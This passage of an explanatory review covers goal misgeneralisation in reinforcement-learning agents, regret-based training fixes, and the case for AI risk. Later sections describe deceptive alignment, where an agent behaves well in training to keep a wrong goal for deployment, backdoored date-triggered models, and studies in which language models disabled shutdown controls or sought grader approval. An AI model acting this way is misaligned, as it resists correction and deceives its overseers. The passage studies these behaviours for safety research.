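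The evidence for an explicit objective is less convincing. The 2025 paper treats the strength of a path's marks as a kind of learned value, since targets strengthen a path and obstacles weaken it. But the marks are also the plan itself, so it is hard to separate the plan from the standard used to judge it. The marks do not record a path's length, even though the training reward penalises every step. The network usually takes the shorter path only because the marks along it meet sooner, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. The network is a mesa-optimiser whose objective differs harmlessly from its reward if "explicitly represented" is read loosely, and a planner with part of its objective built into the way it plans if the phrase is read strictly. The second description seems safer, though the choice hardly affects predictions of what the network will do.

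An agent can misgeneralise its goal without being a mesa-optimiser. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a network to represent a goal, and Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. An agent that has learned to steer towards whatever is bright in the green channel will go skilfully to the wrong object without comparing plans. Conversely, a mesa-optimiser may have exactly the objective its designers intended, and could still cause harm if it pursued that objective by means they didn't want.

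So far, the evidence for the two ideas comes from different networks. Researchers can partly redirect the maze network's wrong goal, but nobody has shown that the network plans. The Sokoban network does plan, but its goal is close to the intended one. Researchers could test the ideas more directly by training a Sokoban player on levels where, for example, every target is beside a wall, and then moving the targets away from the walls. If the player planned routes to the empty squares beside the walls, researchers could look for the objective behind those routes and try to change it.

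Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. Improving its model of the world would normally make the agent behave better in new situations. But if its model of reward is systematically wrong, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent becomes better at planning for the wrong goal.

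## Training methods that make the intended goal more likely

The simplest way to discourage a proxy goal is to train the agent on more distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy earns less than pursuing the intended goal. If the cheese is usually in the corner of the maze, these are mostly the levels where it is somewhere else. But designers often don't know which proxy an agent might learn, so they can't pick these levels by hand. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose using a program to search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return.

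### Average return and worst-case regret

Ordinary training optimises an agent's average return over a fixed mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in their first theorem that an agent that pursues the proxy can pass such training if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, 1 per cent of the levels are distinguishing, and training stops once the agent is within 0.02 of the best possible average. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, which is close enough for training to stop.

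Their alternative uses *regret*, the gap between the return a policy π gets in a level θ and the best return possible there:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

For each policy, an imaginary adversary picks the mix of levels Λ that gives the policy the highest average regret. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest against this adversary:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

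The second theorem is that any policy within a margin ε of this minimum also comes within ε of the best possible return after training, on any mix of the available levels. In the example, the adversary can always pick levels where the proxy agent earns nothing and a better agent would earn 1. The proxy agent's regret is then 1 rather than 0.01, so it fails. It would fail even if only one available level were distinguishing, because the adversary could pick that level every time.

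The proof relies on the policy seeing the whole level, which means that some policy is optimal in every level and so has no regret. The lowest possible worst-case regret (the minimax optimum) is therefore 0, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε under the worst mix, and so under any mix it meets later. The proof doesn't depend on what the proxy is, so designers don't need to know it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return under every mix is within ε of the minimax optimum.

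The guarantee is weaker if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose a coin is behind one of two doors, and the agent can't see which one and has time to open only one. Whatever it does, its regret will be at least 1/2 in one of the two cases. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 1/2, so a policy that needlessly loses 1/2 in other levels can still be a minimax policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the rule so that training goes on to reduce regret in those other levels.

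If the adversary picks levels where the agent's return is low, it will favour those where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese and the agent can learn nothing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the maze, about 80 per cent of the selected levels in most runs were unsolvable, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary levels. Regret avoids this problem because it is 0 in a level that nobody can solve.

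### Three ways of choosing levels

No program can search every mix of levels for every policy. *Unsupervised environment design*, a technique from 2020, approximates the search during training. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes it as a game between a teacher, which proposes levels, and a student, which trains on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two versions of this technique with ordinary training:

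- *Domain randomisation* is the ordinary method. In each round, a program generates new levels from a fixed mix, the agent plays them, and PPO updates the policy.
- *Prioritised level replay* keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In about two rounds out of three, the agent plays newly generated levels without learning from them, and the program estimates its regret in each. The levels with the highest estimates go into the store. In the other rounds, the agent trains on levels from the store, and the program updates their estimates.
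- *ACCEL* works similarly, but the agent trains in about half the rounds. After each of these rounds, the program makes 12 small random changes to the levels the agent has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. It keeps the edited levels that have high estimated regret.

Estimating regret requires a value for the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two estimates. One used the highest return the agent had achieved in the level, and the other calculated the best return exactly from the shortest paths through the maze. Exact calculation is rarely possible in larger problems, but it shows what the training methods could achieve with better estimates.

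### Results in three mazes

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, then tested the agents on distinguishing levels. In the first environment, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and taking the dish without the cheese ended the episode with no reward. The third was a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones.

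| Environment | Share that domain randomisation needed | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10 per cent | All succeeded at 1 per cent, and some below that |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1 per cent | Succeeded at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10 per cent | Succeeded at lower shares with exact regret, but ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation with estimated regret |

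With exact regret, ACCEL succeeded in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tested, even one generated level in 100,000. The agents that failed were still skilled. They did well in ordinary levels, and in distinguishing levels they went to the corner, took the dish or collected too many keys. The share that ordinary training needs seems to depend heavily on the environment, since 2 per cent was enough in CoinRun.

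The dish experiment was designed to make the dish easier to learn than the cheese. The agent's input marked the dish's position six times and the cheese's only once. When the input marked each once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at low shares. Marking the dish more often made domain randomisation much worse but had little effect on the regret-based methods. This suggests that choosing levels by regret can counteract a network's tendency to learn the easier feature.

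Regret-based training took about 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese environments, because the agent has to play many levels just so the program can score them. The extra time doesn't explain the better results. In the dish environment, domain randomisation ran for 1.5 billion steps instead of the usual 200 million, and at the lowest shares it still did worse than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

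The failure in Keys and Chests came from underestimating regret. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it now opens one each time, its estimated regret is 0, although it could open two more. Such mistakes are likely when chests are scarce, because the agent rarely opens several by chance. ACCEL probably worsened this by producing more levels like the ones it had wrongly scored as useful.

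### Better estimates of regret

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, identify a similar weakness in two widely used estimates of regret. In practice, both favour levels that the agent already solves most of the time. One relies on the agent having done well in a level at least once. The other gives high scores to levels where the agent does better than its critic predicted, although on hard levels it more often does worse.

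Mead and colleagues estimate regret by finding a point in an episode where the agent had good prospects and then wasted them. Suppose the critic values the starting square at 0.5. The agent walks to a square valued at 0.9, then turns away and earns nothing. Ignoring discounting, the agent could apparently have earned 0.9, so its regret is at least 0.4. This method works even if the agent has never solved the level. They found that it outperformed the older estimates. They also combined it with a program that builds each level while the agent explores it, and this combination had its largest advantage in large environments.

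It is less clear that the estimate would help with goal misgeneralisation, because it relies on the critic, and the critic in CoinRun had learned to assign high value to the end wall rather than the coin. Mead and colleagues also give a score of 0 to any level the agent has never solved, since a critic that overestimates value could otherwise give high scores to impossible levels. But an agent that always heads for the corner may never have reached the cheese in the levels that would correct it, so those levels would also score 0.

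A newer way of scoring levels has the same problem. If the agent solves a level with probability *p*, the level's *learnability* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses this score because exact regret is impractical to calculate in complex environments. A distinguishing level where the agent succeeds 10 per cent of the time scores 0.09, and one where it never succeeds scores 0. Scoring levels by learnability could therefore help an agent that sometimes reaches the cheese by accident, but not one that never does.

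### What the designers still have to supply

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can generate distinguishing levels, even if they can't identify them. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese, so it couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, ACCEL avoided goal misgeneralisation even though the original mix contained no distinguishing levels. Designers therefore don't have to suspect that the agent will learn to go to the corner, as long as they let ACCEL move the cheese.

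If no available level distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly has no regret for the adversary to find. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a more general result, that many training strategies risk goal misgeneralisation when the environment is ambiguous between goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems will also make better adversaries. Better adversaries should help to find rare levels, but only those the simulator can produce.

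Reading the policy might help designers decide what to vary during training. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) represents policies as decision trees, which choose each action through a series of simple tests that a person can follow. Its example is a gridworld where the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. If a tree never tests where the goal is, the designers know to move the goal during training. The missing test would be much harder to spot in an agent that acts on raw pixels, since a test on a single pixel means little to a reader.

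The other assumption is that the reward function is correct in the levels that distinguish between the goals. This is easy to ensure for the cheese, but in the maze with the yellow line, the designers would first have to decide whether they wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things. Minimax regret could also make a faulty reward function more harmful. If a bug gives an enormous reward in one rare level, an agent that doesn't exploit the bug has enormous regret in that level, so the adversary will keep picking it until the agent learns to exploit the bug.

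### Asking an expert

An agent could instead ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh and colleagues let their CoinRun agent ask an expert, which was a second agent trained with the coin in random places. At each step, the first agent could choose its own action or let the expert choose. The researchers tested each method on 1,000 levels.

Five rules for asking used the agent's uncertainty about its next action. For example, the agent might ask whenever its most probable action had an unusually low probability compared with training. The other two used a program that detects unusual inputs, applied either to the picture or to the network's internal numbers. The agent collected more coins with each of the seven rules than it did alone. However, asking at random moments worked better than the five rules based on uncertainty and about as well as the other two.

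The rules based on uncertainty failed mainly because the agent asked for help too late, usually at the far wall, after the level didn't end as it had in training. An agent with a wrong goal can be quite sure what to do next, so measuring its uncertainty is a poor way to detect that the goal is wrong. Random requests probably helped because some came before the agent had passed the coin.

Trinh and colleagues also trained rules for asking directly on the test levels, to see how well such rules could work. These did far better than the other rules, and better than letting the expert play alone. The rule that used the picture asked for help in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The rule that used the agent's internal numbers asked in 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent without it, often near ledges. These rules aren't a practical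 solution, because designers who had the test levels could train the agent on them instead.

The experiments did not penalise the agent for using the expert's time. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) subtract a penalty from the reward for every step the expert controls. At the largest penalty they consider, handing over the whole task earns a reward of about zero. They compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method was consistently the best. All of them performed well below the best rule the researchers could find with access to the test conditions.

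Danesh and colleagues wanted to choose among rules without using the expert or the test levels, so they trained a weaker copy of the agent on fewer levels and used the original agent in place of the expert. This is a sensible way to imitate a lack of skill, but it may be less useful for goal misgeneralisation, because a weak copy that gets lost behaves very differently from a skilled agent that goes to the wrong place.

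### Describing the goal in words

An agent that receives a reward of 1 for reaching the coin can't tell from the reward alone whether the coin or the corner mattered, but the instruction "go to the coin" names the goal. Giulio Starace's master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), explores giving agents instructions such as "go to the key". Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the aim as influencing the agent's inductive bias so that it favours the intended goal among those that fit the training.

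An instruction helps only if the agent has learned to use it. If every episode includes the instruction "go to the coin" and the coin is always in the corner, the agent can ignore the instruction and still earn full reward. The agent needs training in which different instructions require different behaviour in the same surroundings. This shifts some of the work from varying the levels to varying the instructions.

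The evidence so far is discouraging. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (2023), Dorn and colleagues trained agents in a simple environment where the researchers could specify only some of the goals explicitly. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain an agent's choice. The researchers suspect that subtle features of the environment acted as hidden instructions. The robots that kept reaching for their usual object after the instruction changed had a similar problem, even though they had trained on language from the start.

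### Feedback from a language model

If designers can generate levels that reveal an agent's goal but have no reward function for them, a separate judge could evaluate the agent's behaviour there. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used the language model GPT-4 as the judge in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*. They trained a mouse with PPO in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. After 50 million steps, they gave GPT-4 text versions of 300 of the mouse's runs and asked how its training might fail elsewhere. In 80 per cent of queries, GPT-4 identified that the mouse couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location.

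The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, and had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. Because its choices depended partly on which run came first, they presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results. They used these choices to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good a run is. The mouse then trained for another 25 million steps in the original mazes, with the reward model in place of the original reward.

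This improved the mouse's performance in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere for seven of the ten cheese region sizes tested, and made no difference for the other three. The largest gain came when the original region was four squares wide. There was no gain when the cheese had always been in the corner square. The mouse had resumed training in mazes where going to the corner was always correct, so even a perfect reward model could not have penalised it for going there.

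GPT-4 correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese in 77 per cent of 100 cases. Half of the paths did reach it, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. GPT-4 could solve only 10 per cent of mazes itself, and all of those needed three moves or fewer. Nait El Barj and Sautory conclude that a language model can supervise a task it can't do. The result supports this for mazes, where checking a path is much easier than finding one. Newer models would probably judge more accurately, but the method would still need mazes in which the cheese and the corner are in different places.

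Training on a judge's feedback creates another possible proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves that an agent trained to be honest using an evaluator's feedback may instead learn to simulate the evaluator, even if every evaluation in training is correct. In the maze, the mouse would go wherever GPT-4 would prefer, which is the right place until GPT-4 makes a mistake.

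## How a wrong goal and shared subgoals combine into the case for risk

Expert advice, better judges and training levels that distinguish the intended goal from others can all make a wrong goal less likely, but none of them rules it out. The classic case for risk concerns an agent that training has made skilled but that still has a wrong goal. Like many other goals, this one gives the agent reason to acquire resources and avoid correction.

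A wrong goal need not be dangerous. A mouse that skilfully goes to the wrong corner of a maze does no harm. An agent can also resist shutdown without having a wrong goal, as the coffee robot does in pursuing exactly what its owner asked for. *The Veto Variable* extends this point to an agent whose goal is human welfare. Such an agent has no reason to destroy people, but it may still have reason to make them less likely to override it, because that need not harm anyone. The argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect people's corrections to improve its work. A wrong goal makes this resistance much worse, because people then have good reason to correct the agent, and it uses whatever it has acquired for something they don't want.

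### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith uses this reasoning in a longer argument about what will happen by 2070. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* restates the argument's six premises and labels each one. An *aligned* system here is roughly one that has the goals people would want it to have.

| Premise | Claim | Which argument supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents | Neither |
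| Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build them | Neither |
| Alignment Difficulty | Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | Both |
| Power-Seeking | Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways | Instrumental convergence |
| Disempowerment | The problem will grow until humanity as a whole loses power | Neither alone |
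| Catastrophe | This loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | Neither |

Carlsmith makes each of the six premises conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If each had a probability of 0.8, the conclusion's would be about 0.26. The conclusion can't be more probable than the least probable premise, however strong the case for Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking.

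Goal misgeneralisation supports Alignment Difficulty by explaining how a misaligned system could look good enough to deploy. The mouse that trained with the cheese in the corner performs well until someone moves the cheese. But the premise is that aligned systems will be *much harder* to build, and the experiments don't show that. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels helped a lot, although this was easy partly because Langosco and colleagues already knew what to vary.

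Instrumental convergence supports the same premise in a different way. If power helps with nearly every useful goal, it is hard to find a goal that makes an agent useful without also giving it a reason to seek power. Instrumental convergence supports the Power-Seeking premise more directly, but that premise is about what agents will actually do, and an agent with a reason to seek power may still not try because of its other values or because it would probably fail.

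Human disempowerment depends heavily on how capable these systems are compared with people and other machines. Whether it would be a catastrophe is partly a question of values. Some philosophers might say it would not be, because wiser beings could replace us or because our descendants might have suffered.

### What the join requires

The agents that moved right in CoinRun or collected too many keys had wrong goals, but they showed no sign of planning for anything after the episode. A wrong goal gives an agent reason to resist correction only if the goal concerns what happens after the correction.

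Suppose an agent collects six keys per episode, and someone will retrain it after this episode so that it stops collecting them. It can prevent the retraining, but that takes time, so it would collect only four keys this episode. If it cares only about this episode, it allows the retraining, because six keys are better than four. If it also cares about the next ten episodes, it prevents the retraining, because it then gets 4 + 60 = 64 keys instead of six. Wanting keys gives the agent a reason to resist retraining only if it wants them beyond the current episode.

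Ngo and colleagues give several reasons to expect *broadly scoped* goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales or in unprecedented situations. Designers may train agents directly on long tasks, such as running an organisation. A goal without a time limit may also be simpler for a network to represent. And systems often apply what they learn beyond the cases they trained on. InstructGPT, for example, learned from human feedback to follow instructions in English, and then also followed them in French.

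Training can leave it unclear how long a goal lasts. If nothing carries over from one maze to the next, "collect keys in this episode" and "collect keys for ever" call for the same moves, so reward can't distinguish them, just as it couldn't distinguish the coin from the corner. Shah and colleagues' agents that trained for 25 steps kept collecting shields long after step 25, but continuing a habit for 200 steps is very different from planning at step 1 for what will happen at step 200.

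The agent must also be able to make the relevant plan. Ngo and colleagues use the term *situational awareness* for the ability to apply knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing actions. The term doesn't imply consciousness. A highly situationally aware agent can use the fact that it is a machine-learning system and predict how its supervisors will respond to its actions. The Sokoban network plans many moves ahead, but nothing in its puzzles represents the people who could retrain it.

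The best-known experiments on agents in games show wrong goals and shared subgoals separately. Langosco and colleagues' agents pursued unintended goals but had no opportunity to resist correction. OpenAI's hiders took control of the ramps, but they did so to stay hidden, which the game rewarded. To test the two together, researchers might train a mouse in a maze where the cheese is always in one corner and the mouse can learn to block a switch that sometimes stops it. They would then move the cheese and see whether the mouse blocked the switch to reach the empty corner. To distinguish planning from habit, they could also introduce a new kind of switch whose effect the mouse could predict but had never experienced.

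Ngo and colleagues suggest another way to connect the arguments, which requires less planning by the agent. Many real tasks require resources, so training may repeatedly reinforce acquiring them until the agent pursues them for their own sake. The agent that collected more keys than it could use is a small example. An agent that acquired money or computers this way wouldn't need to work out what they were for, but it would probably be worse than a planner at finding unfamiliar ways to get them.

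### How a long-range goal could survive training

An agent with a wrong goal and enough foresight may have reason to behave well during training. Ngo and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. High reward makes supervisors more likely to trust the agent and deploy copies of it. It also makes training less likely to change the agent's goal, because training reinforces whatever produced the high reward.

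Suppose an agent can take action A or action B at each step. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns nothing, but by the agent's own goal B is worth 1 and A is worth 0. An agent that considers only the present step chooses B and earns no reward, so training changes it until it chooses A. A second agent expects 100 more steps of training, followed by 10,000 steps in which nobody will change it. If it chooses B during training, it gains at most 100 by its own goal before training replaces that goal. If it chooses A until training ends and B afterwards, it gains 10,000. Training therefore corrects the first agent but leaves the second agent's goal intact.

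Methods that search for levels where an agent performs badly have serious difficulty with one that always behaves well in training, because the adversary has no regret to find. If the agent can recognise a sign that training has ended, and the adversary can't reproduce that sign, the agent may behave differently afterwards. This would not contradict Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem.

However, the argument requires the agent to acquire a wrong long-term goal, and enough understanding of its own training to protect that goal, before training removes it. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models to behave well or badly depending on the date. In the largest models, this behaviour often survived later safety training, but the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

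### Whether wider training narrows the errors

Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees, and that the case for risk requires extreme misalignment. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly a threat to humanity. Thorstad describes two kinds of misalignment that would be extreme enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent cares far too little about people losing power. In *rapid swamping*, the agent may care about people losing power, but it can achieve so much of something else it values that the gain outweighs the loss.

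For example, suppose an agent counts human disempowerment as a loss of 1,000,000 and each cup of coffee as a gain of 1. If taking power would let it make two million more cups, the coffee outweighs the loss. Raising the penalty to 10 million would only raise the number of cups required. But if each cup adds less value than the last and their total value can never exceed 1,000, no amount of coffee can outweigh the loss.

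Thorstad argues that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to this, and that many of the examples rely on very simple systems. As systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments, such errors should become less varied and less likely, much as they do in humans. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would collect keys without opening chests, it explained why that would be a mistake. It also rejected a plan, from an example of Russell's, to give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster.

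The experiments partly support this, since more varied training helped in CoinRun and Monster Gridworld. Understanding probably helps too. The CoinRun agent may have had no internal representation of the coin, whereas a system that knows what coins are can at least learn to seek them. But a good answer about keys is weak evidence of what a system would do with them. Training selects goals that earn reward and are easy for the network to learn. As Ngo and colleagues point out, the network doesn't choose its goal by considering what its designers meant. A system can therefore understand the intended goal and still acquire another.

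Another reply is that greater skill makes any remaining wrong goal more harmful. Suppose wider training reduces the share of situations in which an agent pursues a wrong goal from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but the agent's greater skill lets it do 100 times as much damage each time. The expected damage is then ten times higher. Ngo and colleagues had already described how this could happen in an agent that plans with a learned model of the world, since a better model also improves the agent's plans for the wrong goal.

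They also doubt that good goals would reliably hold bad ones in check. Their example is an agent that wants both to be honest and to make as much money as possible, but whose idea of honesty differs slightly from ours. Suppose one in 1,000 of its money-making strategies is dishonest by our standards but honest by its own. If the agent considers ten strategies, it has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one like this, but if it considers 10,000, it will find about ten and will use one if it pays better than the rest. This is known as the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem.

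Both calculations assume that a serious enough error remains. If wider training leaves only errors like the excessive taste for green tea, greater skill may add little danger. Thorstad accepts that some errors may escape detection, partly because a system with a harmful goal might have reason to hide it. This makes the lack of known large-scale cases less reassuring, but the difficulty of detecting such goals isn't evidence that they exist.

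### Language-model agents

Language models learn to predict human text before they receive any reward, so they can already represent many goals and imitate people who pursue them. When a model resists shutdown, the behaviour may come from that text, from the reward it was later trained on, or from reasoning about its task.

*Instrumental Choices*, a 2026 preprint by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, tested ten models on seven computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules, such as disabling shutdown controls. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The rates were 17.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, 16.7 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and zero for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Blocking the official procedure raised the overall rate by 15.7 percentage points, while raising the stakes had no comparable effect.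 The shortcut's usefulness therefore seems to matter, but the researchers found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested for a different wrong goal, reward-seeking. They taught models that their grader wanted one thing and someone else, such as the user, wanted another. Apollo Research reports that the average shift towards what the grader wanted was 33 per cent in an unmodified model and 86 per cent in a version trained to exploit flawed rewards. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji looked for a similar effect of reinforcement learning in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it.

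More diverse reinforcement learning may make reward-seeking more likely, a hypothesis that *Physics of RL* supports with a toy model. The reasoning is that working out what the grader wants helps in almost every task, while a goal such as going to the corner helps only in a particular maze. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., December 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help to test hypotheses like this one. But the classic reward-seeker, as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it, wants reward only in the current episode, so it has no reason to seek power that would be useful only after that episode ends.
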